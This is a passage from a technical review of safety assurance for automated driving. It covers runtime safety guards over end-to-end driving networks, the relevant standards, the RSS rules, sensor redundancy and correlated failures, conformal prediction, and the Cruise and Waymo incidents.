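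Each element must be able to meet the requirement by itself. Developers must also look for two kinds of dependent failure. In a common-cause failure, one event disables both elements, as when the planner and the checker lose the same power supply. In a cascading failure, a fault in one element spreads to the other, as when the planner overwrites the checker's memory. Separate software on a shared computer is therefore not enough unless the computer isolates the two programs from each other.

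A less obvious common cause of failure is a list of detected objects that the planner and checker share. Suppose the planner proposes something dangerous in one encounter in 10,000, and the checker misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000. If these failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 100 million encounters. But if both rely on the same camera network, and it misses a pedestrian in one encounter in 100,000, dangerous actions can get through a thousand times as often.

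An integrity level also shows only how rigorously developers have ensured that a component meets its specification. An ASIL D checker that reliably applied the two-second rule would still brake too late on a wet road. ISO 21448, the standard for insufficient specifications and performance, covers that kind of defect.

Guan and colleagues warn that an emergency brake that triggers too often can cause rear-end collisions, so the checker needs a limit on false alarms as well as on missed dangers. In a motorway lane, the fallback may also have to keep steering after the main system has failed, in which case it needs its own power, sensors and access to the brakes and steering.

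### What the newer standards add for learned components

Developers still need evidence about the network even if they give it a low integrity level. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adapts the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. It covers a model's safety requirements, the data used to train and test it, safety analysis, and monitoring after release. For a pedestrian detector, the developer would have to specify which people, lighting and distances the data must include, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

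UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, covers the whole vehicle and its operation. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. An assessor can check whether the developer has considered, for instance, the failure of a shared sensor. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no architecture. Developers must also choose indicators that would show after release that part of the argument was wrong. If the safety case assumes that the checker intervenes once in 1,000 hours and the fleet records ten times that rate, the developer has to revise the safety case.

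### A guard with five rules

Researchers have begun to add checkers to end-to-end models after training. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) built one for TransFuser v6, a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data. The checker changes the model's final command but not its weights.

The command has two numbers. One is throttle minus brake, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and the other is steering. Five rules each calculate a limit on one of them:

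| Rule | When it applies | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A solid object lies in a corridor around the planned path | Throttle and brake |
| Speed | The car exceeds an urban speed limit | Throttle and brake |
| Red light | The car is running out of room to stop at the line | Throttle and brake |
| Pedestrian | Someone is in the crossing area ahead or about to enter it | Throttle and brake |
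| Stability | The steering command is too large for the car's speed | Steering |

The collision rule uses a stopping distance based on RSS. Most of the others convert the distance $d$ to a hazard into the highest speed from which the car can stop, and compare it with a reference speed $v$, usually the car's own:

$$v_{\text{stop}}=\sqrt{2\,a_{\text{brake}}\,d},\qquad u\le\frac{v_{\text{stop}}-v}{v_{\text{comfort}}}$$

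Here $u$ is throttle minus brake, and $v_{\text{comfort}}$ sets how strongly the guard responds. Suppose a red light is 18 metres away, the assumed braking rate is 4 metres per second squared and $v_{\text{comfort}}$ is 5 metres per second. The car could stop before the light from at most 12 metres per second. At 10 metres per second it may use up to 40% throttle, and at 14 it must brake with at least 40% force. The guard also relaxes the red-light limit if the light's colour is uncertain.

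Each rule limits only one of the command's two numbers, so the guard can find the nearest permitted command by clipping each number to its strictest limit. This avoids the unsolvable optimisation problems that can arise with barrier functions. But the guard cannot swerve when braking is not enough, because no rule can add a steering manoeuvre that the model did not propose.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the corrections safe by construction, provided that perception reports the hazard correctly, but the formula alone doesn't prove this. At 14 metres per second, the car in the example is already going too fast to stop in time at the assumed braking rate, yet the rule applies less than half the available braking force. Whether the car stops in time depends on how cautiously the designer has set the braking rate, the buffer before the line and $v_{\text{comfort}}$.

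They tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short simulated routes with 17 kinds of hazard. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard on the same road, but one presents it with objects or layouts the model did not see in training. The table compares the model with and without the guard. The driving score combines progress and infractions, and success means completing a route cleanly.

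| | Familiar: score | Familiar: success | Unfamiliar: score | Unfamiliar: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90.2 | 93.3% | 79.5 | 70.7% |
| Model with guard | 86.7 | 92.3% | 80.0 | 81.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 15% is a relative increase in success on unfamiliar routes, equal to 10.6 percentage points. The guarded model beat the best other learned system, which had a success rate of 75.0% on those routes. A planner with access to the simulator's exact state reached 95.3%, so much of the remaining failure is avoidable in principle.

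The guard reduced collisions with pedestrians from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%, and with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The pedestrian figures correspond to 19 and 9 collisions in 300 runs on the unfamiliar routes. However, infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% of routes to 92.0%, and timeouts increased by 5 to 8 percentage points. These delays are why the driving score on unfamiliar routes hardly changed even though the car crashed less.

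On Bench2Drive, where the model already performed well, the guard lowered its success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%. In the Fail2Drive comparison, the researchers ran the guarded model themselves but took the unguarded results from the public leaderboard, so small differences in set-up could account for part of the change.

### How independent the guard is

The guard relies on outputs that the network exposes (its detected objects, its map of the scene from above and its planned waypoints) and on radar readings. Radar lets the guard brake for a solid object that the network does not recognise, such as an animal or a wall painted to look like open road. The guard has no second source for the colour of a traffic light, so if the network's detector and its map both miss a red light, the guard misses it too.

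By the standard of ISO 26262, the guard is only weakly independent of the network. Developers could not simply assign ASIL D to the guard and QM to the network, because the guard's most important inputs come from the network. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues suggest adding the outputs the guard needs to models that lack them. This would make the guard easier to fit to other models, but it would still depend on the network for those inputs.

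The guard also can't supply a route the model didn't generate. In one test, the model planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard had no safe way to follow it, and the car stopped until time ran out. The driving score penalises a stalled route and a collision alike, which Patiño Idarraga and colleagues consider a limitation. Stopping is usually safer, but a car stopped partly in the oncoming lane is a hazard to other drivers.

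Guan and colleagues find this kind of evidence typical. Most public work on end-to-end driving reports better benchmark results, and formal verification of such large models is much less developed. They want researchers who use a runtime filter to report what triggers it, how often it intervenes and how it affects progress, comfort and infractions. They also ask for confidence intervals on failure rates and for the share of dangerous proposals that the monitor catches.

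The survey excludes proprietary systems described in too little technical detail, so it may understate what companies do internally. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose.

### What developers say about their own cars

Mobileye's *Driving Policy* describes the same division as the 2016 paper and refers readers to it. The company trains its policy by reinforcement learning to negotiate with human drivers, because it considers driving too complex for hand-written decision rules. It also says the car must "guarantee functional safety". The text does not mention Mobileye's RSS rules or how often a safety rule overrules the policy.

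NVIDIA supplies computers, software and driving models to carmakers, and has used the name Halos for its safety products since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks. AEE Mobility's *NVIDIA Unveils Halos OS as a Security Platform for Robotaxis* says the Halos software includes rule-based functions that monitor AI models and keep their behaviour within set limits. NVIDIA has described its system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end model with a conventional safety stack running in parallel.

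This resembles Simplex, but NVIDIA's description includes no switching condition and no measured effect on crashes. The operating system that runs the driving model is designed to meet ASIL D, but that claim doesn't cover the model's manoeuvres.

Waymo says a separate layer in its cars validates the trajectories its learned planner generates. It also publishes crash rates for its driverless cars, which are far stronger evidence of safety than a design description. But those rates depend on the whole service, including its sensors and choice of roads, so they do not show how many crashes the validation layer prevents.

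Tesla and Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, promote end-to-end models and have disclosed less about what can overrule those models. In cars with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver acts as both the decision module and the baseline controller. The driver has to watch the road and take over when needed, and nobody can verify that they will do so in time.

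### Organising the evidence

In October 2026, NVIDIA presented Halos SAFE (Safety Assurance Framework for Evaluation) at its conference in Berlin. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* describes it as a set of tools and procedures for collecting evidence from simulation, hardware tests, road tests and cars already in use. Developers can use the results to support an application for approval, but the framework is not a certification and does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe.

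*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, sets a target rate for each safety requirement. In one example, a driver-assistance system is allowed one serious conflict at unprotected junctions per 20,000 hours of operation. By the $3/p$ rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours without such a conflict. Engineers can then simulate only the junction scenes from those hours.

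They test the simulator by replaying a recorded drive with the same vehicle and software and measuring how far the outcome differs from what happened on the road. This directly addresses only part of the 2017 objection to simulators, because reproducing a drive with the old software does not show how people would react to a new version.

Topan and colleagues put the overall target at one fatality per $10^7$ to $10^8$ hours, about ten times better than their figures for human drivers. The RSS paper's target of $10^{-9}$ per hour is 10 to 100 times stricter. Topan and colleagues add that a good average is not enough if the risk falls mainly on one group, such as pedestrians in high-visibility vests.

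Outside assessors also need to state clearly what they have assessed. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, examined NVIDIA's Level 4 system against ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, but the assessment covered safety management planning and the testing strategy. NVIDIA also runs its own inspection lab, accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, to check that partners' systems on its platform meet these standards and several UN regulations.

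### What regulators ask for

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets requirements for behaviour. If a slower car cuts in, for example, the automated car must avoid a collision when the time to collision at that moment exceeds

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\cdot 6}+0.35\ \text{seconds}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. The rule also requires that the other car's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand. Like RSS, it fixes which crashes the car must be able to prevent, but a manufacturer may meet it with any architecture.

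The UN's vehicle-regulation forum has been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote scheduled for June 2026. Countries have six months to object after the vote, so even on that schedule the regulation could not be in force in October 2026. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests and reports from vehicles in use, but no particular safety mechanism, such as a Simplex switch or a formal rule set. A manufacturer could seek approval for a single end-to-end network, but would need evidence of its safety that does not rely on a verified fallback.

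## What the guarantees assume about sensing, other drivers and the vehicle

Every guarantee described so far applies to the traffic situation as the car's software represents it. A planner can keep a safe distance from every vehicle on its list of objects and still hit one missing from the list. The proofs also assume limits on how hard the car can brake, how hard the vehicle ahead might brake and how quickly the car responds, and someone has to show that the real values stay within those limits.

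### Errors that hide danger

In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide dangerous sensing errors into misses, which make a dangerous situation look safe, and ghosts, which make a safe one look dangerous. Ghosts are dangerous because a car that brakes hard for no reason at high speed may cause the car behind to hit it.

The car can miss a violation even when it detects every object. With the RSS values used earlier, a car must stay about 40 metres behind a lorry when both are travelling at 20 metres per second. If the lorry is travelling at 15 metres per second but the sensors report 20, the correct gap is 51 metres, so the car can be 11 metres too close while its calculation shows no violation.

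*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a monitor for the inputs to RSS. According to the paper, no single threshold separates harmless speed and position errors from critical ones, because whether an error is critical depends on the situation. A monitor simpler than the main perception system can detect only some of that system's errors.

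How long an error lasts can matter more than how often it occurs. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle with imperfect detection. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only up to a rate of about 75%. The longest period without detection had a much larger effect. At ten frames a second, a detector that misses every fourth frame loses the vehicle for a tenth of a second at a time. One that misses 25 frames in a row loses it for 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 50 metres.

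### Three sensing systems and a majority vote

By the testing lemma, direct evidence that dangerous sensing errors occur less than once in $10^9$ hours takes more than $10^9$ hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose avoiding this with three separately developed sensing subsystems, each based on a different technology. Each subsystem judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority.

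If each of the three subsystems misses a danger with probability at most $p$, and the misses are independent, then at least two miss the same danger with probability at most $3p^2$. The same bound applies to ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most $6p^2$. If any one subsystem could trigger the brakes, misses would be rarer, but the car would brake for every ghost.

Full independence is not necessary. The paper assumes only that any two subsystems fail together at most $c$ times as often as independent ones would, which gives

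$$P(\text{dangerous sensing error})\le 6cp^2$$

With $c=1$, a total of $10^{-9}$ requires $p$ to be about $1.3\times10^{-5}$, so each subsystem needs on the order of $10^5$ test examples instead of $10^9$.

The paper's introduction gives this figure in hours, but the derivation counts examples, so the claim works only if each example is a whole hour of driving. If each example is a single judgement and the car makes ten a second, $10^5$ examples take less than three hours, and an error rate of $10^{-9}$ per judgement allows up to $3.6\times10^{-5}$ errors per hour.

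Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the sensors' errors are nearly independent because the sensors rely on different physics. Bad weather impairs cameras but has little effect on radar, while irrelevant metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, but they expect cameras to miss objects and lidar to detect objects that aren't there, so the two would seldom make the same mistake.

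### When sensors fail together

Two independent subsystems that each fail with probability $10^{-4.5}$ per hour, or about once in 32,000 hours, both fail in the same hour with probability $10^{-9}$. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables both, the joint probability is about $10^{-6.5}$, more than 300 times as high.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express this as

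$$P(\text{both fail})\approx\rho p+p^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures. Under their most favourable assumptions, a direct test of a perception system needs 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost over a trillion euros to label. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million images, but with a correlation of just 0.01 the test would need 37 billion.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that the number of observations needed to show that the correlation is low enough is again large, roughly 3 to 14 divided by the failure rate allowed for the whole system. Their formula relies on a normal approximation that is doubtful for such rare events, but counting joint failures directly takes a similar amount of data. By the $3/p$ rule, showing that two subsystems fail together less than once in $10^9$ hours takes three billion hours without a joint failure.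 The claim that $10^5$ hours are enough therefore depends on a physical argument that the correlation is low, which cannot be tested with that little data.

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between the errors of paired neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks trained on the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they trained on separate sets. Giving them different architectures made almost no difference. In another test, networks that saw three-dimensional digits from different directions had less correlated errors, but the gain was much smaller than independent errors would bring. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ more from each other. The experiments show that developing two networks separately is not enough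 to make their failures independent.

Real sensors can also share causes of failure. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes have trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same stopped vehicle. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a calibration fault can shift the perceived positions of objects while every sensor still appears to be working normally. A frozen or late image can corrupt the data before the software combines the sensors' readings.

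*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) suggests adding distance to the RSS gap to allow for known sensor errors. This works if a sensor places a lorry 2 metres too far away, but not if the car fails to detect the lorry.

### Braking on a real road

Even with perfect sensing, a car needs to know how well it can brake. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what this means for RSS in a project that Intel funded while it owned Mobileye. Tyre friction and the slope of the road limit a car's braking. On a downhill slope with angle $\alpha$ and friction coefficient $\mu$, the highest possible rate is

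$$a=g(\mu\cos\alpha-\sin\alpha)$$

where $g$ is gravitational acceleration. With $\mu=0.8$, roughly a dry road, a car can brake at 7.8 metres per second squared on the level and 6.8 on a 10% downhill gradient. On ice with $\mu=0.1$, it can brake at about 1 on the level and cannot slow down at all on the hill.

A car has less friction available for braking in a bend because its tyres also have to turn it. Brakes become less effective when they overheat, get wet or wear out. The vehicle ahead may brake harder than expected because its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres. In snow, it may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

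Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum RSS gap at 25 metres per second for many combinations of braking rates. The table gives some of their results, with braking rates as multiples of $g$. The last column, calculated here from the second, assumes 5-metre cars that all keep exactly the minimum gap.

| Braking the car can guarantee | Gap if the vehicle ahead brakes at up to 1 $g$ | Gap if it may stop instantly | Cars per lane per hour |
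|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 $g$ | 41 m | 72 m | 1,980 |
| 0.3 $g$ | 100 m | 132 m | 860 |
| 0.1 $g$ | 338 m | 370 m | 260 |
| 0.05 $g$ | 695 m | 727 m | 130 |

A car that always allowed for ice would drive too cautiously on dry roads to be useful. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small domains, such as dry level motorway or steep icy road, and proving RSS safe in each domain using limits specific to it. The car then has to estimate which domain it is in. For example, if the temperature is below freezing after recent rain, the car should switch to a domain that allows for patches of ice, even if it hasn't detected any yet.

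They acknowledge that the uncertainty remains. The proof covers driving within a domain, and the chance of being in the wrong domain must be estimated separately. Conditions that change during an emergency stop are especially difficult. If a car begins braking on dry asphalt and slides onto ice, a proof for dry roads no longer applies.

A slippery road can also make a fallback fail. In an example from Werling and colleagues, the road impairs the car's steering control and its ability to slow down quickly, so a fail-safe mechanism that relies on braking may not prevent a collision.

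### Other drivers and late responses

No practical limit covers everything the vehicle ahead might do. Hasuo says that RSS may ignore, for example, a comet that hits the vehicle ahead and stops it at once. Koopman and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a boulder that falls onto the road.

Suppose the vehicle ahead of a car brakes at full strength once every 100 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 is harder than the assumed maximum. The assumption then fails once in a million hours, which is a thousand times the target rate of $10^{-9}$ fatal accidents per hour. Most of these failures would not cause a crash, because the gap is usually longer than the minimum and the following car may be able to brake harder than the rule requires. A developer therefore has to estimate both how often drivers exceed the assumed maximum and how often a crash follows.

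The assumed response time must cover the whole delay from sensor measurement to braking. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds adds almost 10 metres to the 40-metre gap. Delay-resilient shields also allow for late observations, but they need a known maximum delay. If the detector loses a vehicle for a second, the response time effectively increases by a second.

### Carrying uncertainty into the constraint

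A safety rule can account for uncertainty in perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS, in which the perception system outputs a set of possible situations instead of a single one. If the object ahead is either a pedestrian or a cyclist, between 30 and 33 metres away, an action must be safe for both at every distance in that range. If the true situation lies in the set with 99.9% probability, the action is safe with at least that probability. This guarantee requires the perception system's confidence estimates to be accurate.

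Conformal prediction uses data to choose the size of such sets. Suppose a developer has 99 recorded drives that were not used to train the prediction model. The developer measures the prediction error in each drive and uses the 90th smallest error as the radius of the region around a new prediction. The error in a new drive is then within that radius with at least 90% probability. This holds for any distribution of errors, provided the new drive comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

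In *When Environments Shift* (2026), Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues build these regions into a planner. For each recorded drive, they take the largest scaled error over all road users and prediction times, so the regions cover the whole drive at once. If the planner can find a plan that avoids every region at every step, the drive is free of collisions with at least the chosen probability.

The test used a simple simulation with one car and two moving obstacles, and a coverage target of 90%. In ten test environments, the obstacles' speeds and destinations differed from those in the original data. Regions based only on the original data led to frequent safety violations when the car planned once at the start. Replanning reduced collisions even when the regions no longer reliably covered the obstacles' movements. A robust version, which enlarges the regions to allow for the estimated change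 in conditions, kept its 90% coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments. However, it does not account for changes in other road users' behaviour that the car causes.

A 90% guarantee is also far from what a road vehicle needs. With $K$ recorded drives, a finite region can guarantee coverage of at most $K/(K+1)$. Reducing the chance that an error falls outside the region to $10^{-9}$ would take about a billion recorded drives, the same count as in the testing lemma.

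The coverage is also an average. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that coverage can fall far short of the guaranteed level in categories that are rare in the calibration data. If 1% of scenes contain a pedestrian who steps out suddenly, a method could cover none of them and still reach 90% overall by covering 91% of the other scenes. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) adds that coverage applies only to the objects and times included in the calibration, and does not show that the machine can respond in time.

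*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested such methods on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. When the calibration and test data came from the same mix of driving, every method covered at least 90% of cases on average. The 90th-percentile error of a simple constant-velocity prediction hardly changed between Boston and Singapore, at 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. A change of manoeuvre had a larger effect, and regions calibrated on straight driving and tested on turns reached 90.5% coverage only after a correction for the shift. Regions with enough coverage can still be too large to be useful, since a circle with a radius of 24 metres is wider than most motorways.

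### A pedestrian beneath the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, says that the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi pulled over instead of staying where it was. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise and found that the pedestrian's legs were visible to one of the taxi's cameras, but the system did not classify or track her.

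Pulling over after a collision is the kind of manoeuvre a fallback controller performs. A hard constraint against driving over a person would not have prevented the dragging, because the software had not detected anyone beneath the car. A rule to stay still after every collision could have prevented it even if the car did not recognise the pedestrian, but the car would still have to detect the collision, and stopping in traffic can create other dangers.

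The crash shows that a manoeuvre intended to reduce risk can cause serious injury when the list of objects is wrong. It does not refute a conditional proof, because such a proof would assume correct detection. A single crash also doesn't show how often that assumption fails.

### Stopped school buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. In a November 2025 letter to Waymo, the Austin school district counted 19 times since the start of the school year that the company's driverless taxis had illegally passed its buses. In one case a student was still in the road. The district said that five of the violations came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles the following month.

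The rule is explicit, but to obey it the car has to recognise the bus and its signals, work out whether the rule applies on that road, and remain stopped until the signals go off. The district's letter describes what the taxis did, but not which of these steps failed. A hard constraint would have prevented the violation if the software recognised the signals and the planner drove on anyway, but it would never have applied if the software missed the signals. The violations after the update show that a software change alone does not prove that the car now obeys the rule.

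### The cost of wider assumptions

A developer can make assumptions fail less often by widening them, but this makes merging harder. Suppose a 5-metre car merges at 25 metres per second and must leave the RSS gap both ahead and behind. If every car is guaranteed to brake at 0.6 $g$, and the vehicle ahead may brake at up to 1 $g$, the merge needs 86 metres of free road, or 3.4 seconds between vehicles. If the guaranteed rate falls to 0.3 $g$, it needs 205 metres, or 8.2 seconds. If 1,000 vehicles pass an hour at random, about 38% of gaps are long enough in the first case and 10% in the second. This simple calculation ignores drivers who slow down to let the car in.

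A similar trade-off appeared in simulated driving. Hu and colleagues' planner failed to find an acceptable path about twice as often when it also checked less likely predictions. The verified policy at the Aachen junctions reached its goal much less often than the unverified one.

### Whether the burden of evidence becomes smaller

A conditional proof requires evidence for its assumptions rather than for the policy. This is practical because measurements of tyre friction or of other drivers' braking remain useful after a company retrains its policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that developers can test sensing on recorded drives after each major update, since any reasonable policy has only a minor effect on what the sensors encounter. That argument is weaker for other drivers, who respond to how the car behaves.

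The saving in driving hours depends on whether developers can study failed assumptions without waiting for them to occur on the road. Suppose an assumption fails once in 100,000 hours, and one failure in 10,000 leads to a death, which meets the target of $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the $3/p$ rule, checking the first rate takes about 300,000 hours. Checking the second takes about 30,000 failures without a death, which would require three billion hours of ordinary driving. Engineers can produce some failures on purpose with far less driving, for example by wetting a test track or switching off a sensor. It is unclear how many dangerous failures they can produce this way, and how many come from combinations that nobody thought to test.
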